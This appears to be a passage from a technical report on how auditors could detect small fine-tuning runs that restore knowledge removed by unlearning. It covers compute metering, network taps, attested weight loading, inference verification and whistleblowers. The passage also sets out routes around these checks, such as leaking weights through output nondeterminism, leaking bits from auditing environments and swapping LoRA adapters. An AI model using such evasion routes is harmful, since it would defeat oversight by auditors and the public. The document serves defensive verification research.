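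However, errors by different monitors are probably not independent, because chips in one server share cooling, software and usually the same job. In Kimpson's experiment, the monitor flagged 0.1% of the windows from an idle chip on one day and 9% the next. A software update or new model that changed the current on thousands of chips at once could set off all their monitors.

### Clusters where training is allowed

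All of these methods help a certifier most where the rules forbid training. If a chip that should only serve customers is training, the auditor can ask the developer to explain why, without needing to know what the model was learning. But Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that permitted fine-tuning would also trigger their building detector. A developer that sells a fine-tuning service would have to run it on separate chips, or its customers' jobs would repeatedly set off alarms.

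Training is normal on research chips, so even a perfect detector would report training there all day. Research takes 68% of compute in Dean and Larsen's example, or 340,000 of the reference developer's chips. Earlier estimates gave about 230,000 jobs per reporting period that were similar to case A in size and duration. Telemetry could help an auditor set aside the jobs that were only tests or data preparation, but every fine-tune, including a relearning run, would still need an explanation.

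More precise sensors probably wouldn't distinguish fine-tunes on different texts, because those runs can perform identical operations. Detailed kernel records have the same limitation. An unlearning run might be somewhat easier to recognize. Negative preference optimization, for example, adds a forward pass through a frozen copy of the model to every step. None of these studies tested whether that extra pass is visible, and a relearning run is an ordinary fine-tune, so it adds nothing comparable.

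Kimpson's check for undeclared work does not solve the problem either. The reference must include every declared workload, but a research cluster runs new code every day. Kimpson did not test how the effort grows with the number of workloads. Even with a complete reference, a relearning run would probably match the signature of a fine-tune that the developer had already declared.

An auditor can still use telemetry to check the developer's log, even on research chips. If the scheduler records a chip as idle while its counters show the repeating pattern of training, a job is missing from the log. The counters could also show when each stretch of training started and stopped within a long allocation that the scheduler recorded as one job. The auditor could then ask what each stretch was for and whether it started from the certified model. An accidental relearning run would still look like a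 routine fine-tune until somebody tested the resulting model.

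## The metering detail that would show a small run

A sensor on one chip can reveal training within seconds, while an auditor who checks only the total for a large fleet can miss an undeclared run of 5 million GPU-hours. Much of this gap comes from how finely compute is metered. If the auditor kept a separate balance for each server and hour, a run the size of case B would stand out. But the auditor would still need to know which model the run changed, and would know nothing about servers without a meter.

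### A balance for each server and hour

Case B, the fine-tune of a trillion-parameter model, uses about 420 GPU-hours. That is 2.5 parts in a million of the reference developer's two-week total, far too little to notice. On 64 chips, a tight fit for a model that large, the run takes about 6.5 hours.

Suppose the auditor instead keeps a balance for each eight-chip server in each hour. Each of these cells has a capacity of 8 GPU-hours. The run occupies eight servers for 6.5 hours, so it uses 52 cells' worth of capacity and fills at least 40 cells completely. If the developer's records list those servers as idle, all 8 GPU-hours in each full cell are unexplained. The 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope to reach for a whole company would be only about 0.5 GPU-hours in one cell, so it couldn't hide the run.

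Smaller balances help because the same percentage error covers fewer GPU-hours. They also replace some estimates with direct checks. The auditor has to estimate how many of a fleet's hours went to spare chips and repairs, but can check whether a single server was working in a given hour. Random errors cancel less within one cell than across a fleet, so the percentage error per cell will probably be larger, but it could be much larger without hiding case B. Under the 3.3 rule used for the fleet total, the auditor could still detect a completely filled cell if the error's standard deviation were 30% of the cell's capacity.

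Case A, the 1.5 GPU-hour fine-tune, is harder to detect. It runs on one server for eleven minutes and fills about 18% of a cell, or a smaller part of each of two cells if it crosses the hour. An error of 6% would probably leave it visible, but an error of 20% would hide it. The 36-second unlearning run estimated for the TOFU benchmark fills about a tenth of a percent of a cell, which is too little to detect at this level.

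The auditor also has many more balances to check. With one for each server in each hour, the reference developer's 62,500 servers produce 21 million over a 336-hour reporting period. If the auditor wrongly flags 1% of them, 210,000 need an explanation. At 15 minutes each, that is full-time work for about 650 people.

Looking for flags that occur together would reduce the work. On 64 chips, case B fills at least five whole hours in a row on each of its eight servers. If false flags were independent, a server somewhere in the fleet would show five in a row by chance about once in 18 years. But the same run on 256 chips takes an hour and a half, so it would never trigger a five-hour rule. False flags also come in groups, since a job logged under the wrong server can make many hours look wrong at once.

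### The cost of finer readings

The table compares five levels of detail for the reference developer. It assumes five sites of 100,000 chips each, 50 clusters of 10,000 chips each, and 100 bytes per reading. For the first three levels, the smallest visible run is 6% of one cell's capacity. Data volumes cover two weeks, except for the monthly reading.

| Level of detail | Smallest visible run | Data volume | What stays unknown |
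|---|---|---|---|
| Site and month | 4.4 million GPU-hours | Less than a kilobyte | Which jobs ran, and when |
| Cluster and day | 14,400 GPU-hours | 70 kilobytes | Which jobs ran |
| Server and hour | 0.5 GPU-hours | 2 gigabytes | What kind of work it was, and on which model |
| Chip and second | A few seconds of training on one chip | 60 terabytes | Which model and which text |
| Single forward or backward pass | One pass, if the auditor checks its record | Terabytes of hashes, and up to 46 petabytes of stored traffic | Whether the training restored the knowledge |

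Case B is still 34 times too small to see in a daily reading for a whole cluster, but it is easy to see in an hourly reading for a single server. The hourly readings need only about 2 gigabytes of storage. Readings from every chip every second need 60 terabytes, the size of 30 copies of case B's model, so storage is not much of an obstacle at either level. Explaining the flagged readings takes far more work than storing them, and the monitors that read single chips have the same problem with false alarms.

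The last row is based on estimates for customer traffic, which uses 19% of the fleet in Dean and Larsen's example. A working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, assumes that a fleet of 200,000 chips would handle about 17 billion requests a day. At that rate, the reference developer's 95,000 serving chips would handle about 110 billion in two weeks, and a 32-byte hash for each would take 3.6 terabytes. The developer would also have to keep the traffic behind the hashes. The 46-petabyte estimate assumes that the chips run at full speed and send each word fragment in its own message with 200 bytes of packaging. A developer that could rebuild the packaging at an auditor's request would need to store much less.

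### Five requirements

To find a small run and connect it to an unlearning claim, an auditor needs:

1. readings that are frequent enough;
2. readings for small enough units of hardware;
3. a link from each reading to a model and a dataset;
4. meters that the developer can't alter without anyone noticing;
5. readings from every chip that could have done the run.

Existing chips come close to supplying readings as often as an auditor needs them. One reading a minute is enough to show that a server was busy during an hour, but recognizing training by its rhythm takes at least two readings per training step. Kimpson and colleagues illustrate their building detector with a large training run that takes 0.9 steps a second and a fine-tune that takes a step every two seconds. One reading a second is too slow for the first and barely fast enough for the second. Small runs on few chips need less frequent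 readings because their steps are longer, about 4.4 seconds in case A and about 8 seconds in case B on 64 chips. Operators who now save a reading every 15 or 60 seconds would have to save them more often, but the chips can already supply them.

The hardware also provides nearly enough detail, because the counters are built into the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of AI chips, and reports that the H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic to other chips.

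None of these counters records which model or text a chip was using, so they do not meet the third requirement.

The counters also have weak protection against tampering. Ansari points out that they were designed for debugging, so anyone with access to the chip's firmware interfaces can reach them. Adapting them would be the cheapest way to meter chips, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined cheater and recommends it mainly for domestic rules where companies cooperate. An auditor could instead attach a separate meter, like the current probe that Kimpson used. That experiment involved one chip, with sensors from the engineering firm Amodo Design. The reference developer has 500,000 chips, and somebody would have to install and protect the probes.

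Existing records cover only some of the chips that matter. Ansari rates cloud billing records as ready to use now, but notes that each provider sees only its own machines and that no one's records cover chips that companies own and run themselves.

Several proposals try to add the missing link between the metering record and a model, and to protect that record. Two of them, network taps and guarantee processors, are still mostly at the design stage.

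### Network taps

The MIRI draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a way to check compliance with an AI treaty between rival states. The system is meant to record enough evidence to identify every pass a model makes through its input, which chips ran it, and when.

The chips sit in groups behind a guarded boundary, and data can enter or leave only over monitored cables. A group used to serve customers could be as small as a few hundred chips. A network tap on each cable copies the traffic and produces the hashes for the verifier, while the developer keeps the traffic and a list of what each part was. A glass splitter in the cable gives the developer an exact copy of what the verifier receives, so the developer can check that the tap sends no secrets.

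The verifier later checks a random sample of the traffic in a sealed auditing environment inside the developer's building, where at least three separate small clusters repeat the work. The developer's side trusts one, the verifier's side trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. The environment releases an answer only if the clusters agree.

Recording single passes also means random checks need much less compute. By the sampling formula used for declared runs, a 95% chance of finding case B, which uses 2.5 parts in a million of capacity, would take about 1.2 million checks. If each check repeated a whole job of average size, 45 GPU-hours, the checks would use 54 million GPU-hours, almost a third of the fleet's capacity. Repeating a single forward pass over 2,048 tokens would take about ten seconds of chip time even for a trillion-parameter model, so all 1.2 million checks would use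 3,400 GPU-hours.

The same calculation for case A gives about 345 million checks and a million GPU-hours, or 0.6% of capacity. These are minimums because loading models and reproducing rounding errors would add to the work.

According to the draft, cryptographic proofs would replace the auditing environment if they become practical. It cites a system that needs 803 seconds on one chip to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 1.2 million proofs would take about 270,000 GPU-hours, or 0.16% of the reference developer's capacity. Proofs for larger models would take longer.

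Random checks would not catch an accidental relearning run that the developer honestly recorded. But a certifier could use the record to ask for every training job that started from the certified model. Software in the auditing environment could then read the training text and report only a verdict. The draft suggests using AI agents for this, although it lists their resistance to manipulation as an open question. Since the developer keeps the data, a certifier could repeat the search years later with better software.

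Taps are harder to use for training than for serving because chips that train together exchange enormous amounts of data over fast internal cables. The draft says that the boundary around a training run might have to enclose the whole cluster, unless taps can sample the internal traffic. Amodo Design is testing whether ordinary optical splitters work at those speeds. Cases A and B are small enough to fit inside one group of a few hundred chips, so a tap at the boundary would capture the model and the training text going in and the new weights coming out, but none of the training steps in between. Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the problem of confirming, from the traffic between chips, that a cluster ran only the declared jobs.

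Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give a more detailed design for a tap at the edge of a data center. They say the tap does not directly prevent an undeclared job inside, but makes it hard to get the results out unseen. That could be enough to catch a relearned model that serves customers. The training run might have taken eleven minutes, but the model would then answer requests all day. If an auditor repeated almost any small sample of those requests with the declared weights, the answers would not match. This works only if the developer claims to be serving the unlearned model, because the answers will match if it has declared the relearned version as a routine update.

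Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the device as a whole. Their simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. They note that other researchers have built similar filters that work at full speed. They expect a demonstration device to require a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus a smaller amount for parts. The largest remaining gap is that a model's answers vary slightly in ways the auditor can't reproduce, and a dishonest developer could use that variation to send data out. They estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second this way in the worst case, enough to move a 1-terabyte model in less than three days. Making the chips' arithmetic exactly repeatable would close most of this gap.

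The MIRI draft sets targets for its system, which should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and which operators should be able to install on existing chips within weeks or months. Customer data and business secrets would not leave the building, even encrypted. The auditing environment would be the weak point for secrecy, because it handles model weights on machines that the other side controls. The draft warns that leaking even a few bits there could matter, and that someone could leak one bit each time they made a machine give a wrong answer. It therefore proposes a limit on how many failures either side will tolerate.

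### Memory wiping

A tap records data as it moves, but an undeclared model might already be in a server's memory when monitoring starts. The MIRI draft suggests wiping the memory in a way the verifier can check. The verifier fills all of it with random data and then asks the server to return randomly chosen pieces. A server that had kept something else would have had to discard some of the random data to make room, so it couldn't return those pieces in time. Anything found in memory later must have come in through a tap or been computed on the server since the wipe.

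Wiping the working memory of a group of chips takes tens of minutes, and wiping its solid-state drives takes hours. If the reference developer took every chip out of use for a half-hour wipe once per reporting period, it would lose 250,000 GPU-hours, which is about 600 times what case B uses but only 0.15% of capacity. Doing this every day would use about 2%.

The draft treats wiping as an optional addition to the taps. Amodo Design has run some initial experiments. In large clusters, the method may need a network probe that can tell whether an answer came from one server's memory or its neighbor's, and nobody has yet shown that a probe can do this.

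### Guarantee processors

Petrie and colleagues would put the meter next to the chip, in the same sealed case. The meter is a second processor, which they call a guarantee processor, and it handles everything that enters or leaves the chip. It issues a signed receipt for each intermediate result, stating how much computation the result took. The receipt can also include hashes of the data. Each receipt builds on earlier ones, so the receipts for a finished model go back to its random starting weights.

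With receipts, the certifier could look for a relearning run by reading the receipts for the weights that the developer released, instead of searching 3 million jobs for one that changed the certified model. Any training after the unlearning run would appear there, even if it took only a few GPU-hours. A run on a different copy of the model would not appear, but the guarantee processors could also log where they sent the weights, which would let a developer show that no copy had left a known set of chips.

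The receipts wouldn't show whether a training text was dangerous. Petrie and colleagues suggest checking that all the data came from previously audited datasets, which they call a naive solution. This might work quite well against accidental relearning if the auditors knew which harmless-looking texts tend to bring back removed knowledge.

The design keeps most details secret, but claims about training data are harder to check. Petrie and colleagues concede that auditing specific datasets might not protect privacy. They also have not settled how to stop a developer from disguising earlier computation as ordinary training data.

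Petrie and colleagues write that the system's high physical security and the software for checking claims "could take several years" to build. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another 4 years to become widespread enough. The review also notes that nobody has published a measurement of how much a guarantee processor would slow the chip down. Ansari describes simpler on-chip meters that would take up less than 1% of an H100's area, but these would only count operations and would not link them to a model.

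There may be quicker options. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers adding the hardware to existing chips as well as building it into new ones, and discusses firmware and software changes. One option uses the network card already in a server as the guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions might rely on locks, seals and cameras for much of their physical security, which could be enough for a certifier dealing with a cooperative company.

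### Chips outside the audit perimeter

These meters record only the chips they are attached to, and small runs need few chips. Case A needs one server for eleven minutes, and case B needs eight servers for less than a working day. Restoring knowledge that a trillion-parameter model never learned would take an estimated 5,600 GPU-hours, or about three and a half days on those eight servers. One university cluster delivered 810,000 GPU-hours in part of a year, enough for more than 1,900 runs the size of case B.

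Proposals for detecting hidden chips target much more compute than a small fine-tuning run uses. Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centers and large scattered collections of chips as a separate problem from accounting for known ones. A few rented servers don't fall into either of these hidden categories. Cankaya and colleagues leave undeclared compute elsewhere out of their design.

Cloud providers have records of the chips they rent out. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits of each customer's total compute, supported by a platform for providers to share information. It would still be hard to identify a run of 1.5 GPU-hours from that total, and the person who restores the knowledge may not be the developer's customer or employee.

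The certifier therefore needs to know whether the model's weights can leave the audit perimeter. If the developer publishes them, anyone with a suitable server can retrain the model, and meters in the developer's fleet won't record it. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that under their own design, weights that reach ordinary chips without encryption can be fine-tuned there. They consider restrictions on very small computations "largely futile" because people can always find some unrestricted chips, and they expect hardware guarantees to work mainly for the largest AI projects.

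A developer that keeps the weights private has a better case. The perimeter has to include every chip that could load the model, including those of any cloud company that serves it for the developer, but it can leave out the rest of the developer's fleet. The developer could also keep the certified model only on serving chips and forbid all training there. The power and telemetry methods would then be enough to raise an alarm if someone trained on those chips. To fine-tune the model again, the developer could copy it to a small research cluster with fuller records.

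This arrangement depends on the weights never going anywhere else. Petrie and colleagues propose encrypting them so that only approved chips with guarantee processors can read them. Until such chips exist, a certifier must rely on the developer's ordinary security and on records of large file transfers. If one copy of the 140-gigabyte model in case A leaves without a record, the certifier won't meter any later runs on that copy.

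## Evidence from model weights and staff

A relearning run does harm only if somebody uses the resulting model, whose weights differ from those the certifier examined. The certifier can therefore check the weights in use instead of searching for the run. If the machines that answer customers hold exactly the weights that passed examination after unlearning, no later run has affected those customers, however short it was.

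Even one training step changes the hash of a model's weights, so a hash check works for a run of any size. If a team unknowingly restores removed knowledge, the new hash is still reason enough to examine the model again.

A certifier needs a hash of the examined weights, proof that the serving machines loaded weights with the same hash, and a way to confirm that those weights produced the answers customers receive.

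### Attested loading

A developer could report any hash it liked, so the serving machine has to calculate the hash in a way the developer can't change. Trusted execution environments, which are protected parts of processors, allow this through attestation. When software starts in one, the hardware signs a measurement of that software with a key the machine's owner can't extract. Anyone can then check the signature using the hardware maker's public key.

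*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for checking that the model a developer serves is the one that was audited. The auditor's tests and the developer's encrypted weights go into a protected environment, which runs the tests and publishes a signed record of the result and hashes of the weights and tests. When the developer later loads a model to serve customers, another protected environment compares the model's hash with the record and stops if they differ. Each answer carries a signed statement linking it to the model, the prompt and the test result.

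The developer can keep its weights secret while a certifier verifies their hash. In a design from *Attestable Audit* (2026), an open-source serving program hashes the weights as it loads them. A certifier can read the program's code, use attestation to confirm that the machine is running that code, and then trust the hash.

The prototype that Schnabl and colleagues built ran on ordinary processors, at 21.7 times the cost of using a GPU. Newer AI chips have the protection built in. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports the slowdown on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. Inference slowed by about 1% to 3% with good settings and 30% to 40% with poor ones. A 1% to 3% slowdown across the reference developer's 95,000 serving chips would amount to 320,000 to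 960,000 GPU-hours every two weeks.

Asad and Grunseid did not test the protection against an attacker or spread a model across several servers. Case B's 2-terabyte model would need more than one server, because eight B200s have only about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory.

Attestation also depends on trusting the hardware maker. A certifier working with a cooperative company may accept that, but *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that rival states will not trust commercial vendors to resist government pressure.

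### Recomputing sampled answers

A certifier can also check which model produced a set of answers, which researchers call inference verification. The certifier takes a sample of real prompts and answers and repeats the calculation with the examined weights on a trusted machine.

Rounding differences make it difficult to reproduce a model's answer exactly, as they do for training runs, and models also choose each token partly at random. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) handles the randomness by giving the provider and the verifier the same seed, the number from which software generates its random choices. The verifier then runs the whole answer through the model at once, which is three to five times as fast as generating it, and works out which token it would have chosen at each position.

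When the weights and settings match, more than 98% of the provider's tokens are the same as the verifier's. For the rest, the verifier measures how far the provider's token scored below the verifier's own choice and averages this gap over many tokens. Rounding differences usually cause small gaps, while a substantially different model causes larger ones.

The researchers tested the method on three models with 8 billion to 30 billion parameters. They measured detection by AUC at a false alarm rate of 1%, where 1 means the test separates honest from altered outputs perfectly and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing. With 300 tokens, the method detected a copy whose weights they had compressed to four bits each, with an AUC above 0.999. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect compression of only the model's working memory. If the provider also saved small fingerprints of the model's internal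 calculations, two tokens were enough to detect the four-bit copy.

When honest answers from the 30-billion-parameter model came from two types of GPU, the standard score could not reliably detect the two smallest changes. It could reliably detect them when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

None of the altered versions was a fine-tuned model, which is what a relearning run produces. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested fine-tuning in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They sent each model the letter "x" and compared the probabilities each version gave for the first token of its reply. Ten replies from each version were enough to detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, and the AUC across all the changes they tested was 0.915.

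LoRA was much harder to detect than ordinary fine-tuning. In the smallest model tested, one LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step, and 256 LoRA steps changed them about as much as one ordinary step. These steps were very gentle, each using a single conversation, so a run that restores knowledge would probably change the model more.

A model's internal activity may identify a LoRA fine-tune better than its answers do. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) compared two LoRA fine-tunes of the same model, each trained on a random set of examples. A simple classifier could tell them apart from their internal activity with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 across five model designs. But the classifier had learned from examples of both fine-tunes, and a certifier would have no example of an undeclared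 relearned model.

Recomputing answers takes little compute. Suppose 1% of a trillion-parameter model's answers came from a relearned version. By the sampling formula used for declared runs, 299 samples would include at least one of those answers 95% of the time. At 5,000 tokens each, checking all 299 would take about two GPU-hours. A 1% false alarm rate would produce about three false alarms, which the certifier could recheck using more tokens. Some samples should be about the removed subject, because a relearned model may answer questions on unrelated subjects, such as recipes, almost exactly as the certified one does.

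### Exactly repeatable answers

If the certifier could repeat an answer exactly, a single wrong token would be enough to start an investigation. Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to exact repetition that remain even with the same model and inputs, and describe a remedy for each.

| Obstacle | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Deliberate randomness in choosing tokens | Record the random seeds |
| Mixture-of-experts models that route a request according to others in its batch | Repeat the whole batch |
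| Rounding that depends on the order of additions | Use whole-number arithmetic, or systems that fix the order |
| Numbers too large for their format | Let them wrap around instead of stopping at the maximum |
| Different rounding rules | Agree on one rule |
| Hardware faults | Repeat calculations with large discrepancies |

Hardware faults should be rare. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found up to one or up to 30 memory errors per billion hours of use. At the higher rate, the reference developer's serving chips would have about one error every two weeks. Whole-number arithmetic may be harder to accept because converting the weights creates a slightly different model. The certifier would have to examine the converted version.

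The developer must also store the prompts and answers. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of inference, so privacy is the larger concern. Some AI companies let customers opt out of data storage. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping records for a short period, perhaps days, especially when checks find no discrepancies.

### Updates, compressed copies and add-ons

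Every legitimate update also changes the hash of a model's weights, so the certifier has to examine the new version. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve models, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or under 0.6 per endpoint per year. Their method can't distinguish a new model from a change in hardware or software, and none of the providers they contacted confirmed a change.

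Models that other companies host may differ from the original even without an update. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the reference weights. A certifier should expect many mismatches with ordinary causes, and these results are not evidence of relearning.

One such cause is compression, which providers use to reduce costs. Schnabl and colleagues have a protected environment compress the model and sign a record linking the hashes of the original and the compressed copy. The record proves where the copy came from, but the certifier should still test the copy because compression alters the weights. Schnabl and colleagues note that the same step could cover fine-tuning. Asad and Grunseid found that protection slowed training on eight chips by 10% to 13%, which would add about 0.2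 GPU-hours to case A.

Each new examination should include attempts to relearn the removed knowledge. The small size of fine-tuning runs makes this easier for the certifier. Ten attempts the size of case B would use 4,200 GPU-hours, or 25 parts per million of the reference developer's capacity. Expert time is likely to be a tighter limit than compute.

A server can load the certified weights and then add a LoRA adapter, which changes the model's answers without changing the hash of the original weights. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the base model and the adapter together at startup. A server that switches adapters between customers would need to repeat this for each adapter.

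A developer that sells fine-tuning could have a very large number of adapters. Jin and colleagues report that customers have fine-tuned hundreds of thousands of models through OpenAI's service. The certifier could decide which adapters to examine first by estimating what text each was trained on. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) reports that a simple classifier identified the subject area of the training data from the fine-tune alone, even for datasets left out of the classifier's training. The model's internal activity and outputs were more informative than statistics on the changed weights. The experiment covered only one base model. Examining the biology adapters first would also miss an adapter that restored biology knowledge after training on unrelated text.

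### Internal use and stolen copies

Checks on the machines that serve customers don't cover models that a developer's own staff use on research chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives an example of a treaty rule that would require approval before any model is deployed, including internally. A developer could use attestation on the machines that serve its employees. But researchers who train models need machines that load unexamined weights every day, so some internal use would escape the check.

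The certifier also cannot monitor stolen copies, because a thief can run them on chips outside the audit perimeter. Inference verification can slow one kind of theft. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) considers an attacker who controls a serving machine and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. Recomputing the answers limits how much the attacker can hide in them. For a 1-terabyte model with 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, the paper estimates that this would lengthen the theft from about one day to more than 200. The method does not protect backups or development machines.

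Even a perfect match proves only that customers are using the model the certifier examined. That model may still contain suppressed knowledge that the examination missed.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

People who work for the developer may know about a run that left no useful record. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programs and interviews as separate layers of verification, either of which could reveal a violation on its own. They consider both relatively simple and well precedented, but are uncertain how effective they would be. The success of a whistleblower program depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are, while the success of interviews depends on whether those people can lie convincingly.

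Many people usually work on a frontier model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 credited contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 85 of them core, and 529 to Meta's Llama 3. A relearning run may need only one or two engineers with access to the weights.

Suppose everyone who knows about a violation has a 5% chance of reporting it, and each decides independently. The chance that somebody reports it is about 10% with two people, 79% with 30, and 99% with 85. The real chance for two people could be lower, since a manager who wanted to keep the run secret could choose the most loyal engineers.

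An unlearning program involves more people than a small fine-tuning run. Somebody has to collect the hazardous texts, probably with help from biologists, and engineers have to try different settings while others test the results. If the developer made up the program, everyone who supposedly worked on it would know. An interviewer could ask them separately which settings failed and why, and check whether they have the knowledge their jobs require. Like reconciliation, interviews are therefore better at confirming that unlearning happened than at ruling out a later fine-tuning run.

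Interviews could also help with accidental relearning, because an engineer can say which texts went into a routine fine-tune and whether anyone then tested the model for the removed knowledge. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees check what their employer has declared about their work, on a computer whose screen neither the company nor the verifier can see. An engineer might then notice that a run from the previous month was missing.

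A whistleblower program needs to protect the people who use it. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers could meet every employee for the same length of time, so that whistleblowers don't stand out. They also discuss financial rewards, which could encourage false accusations unless verifiers independently confirm each claim before paying.

Technical checks can increase the number of people who would know about a violation. To make a serving machine report the certified hash while it ran other weights, a developer would probably need specialists who could defeat the chip's protections. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. Perhaps a handful of groups are very good at finding attacks on these protections, and they know one another.

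AI agents could further reduce the number of witnesses by doing work that now requires engineers. Baker and colleagues suggest that a rule could require developers to train these agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer could remove that training, but the people who did so would become potential witnesses.
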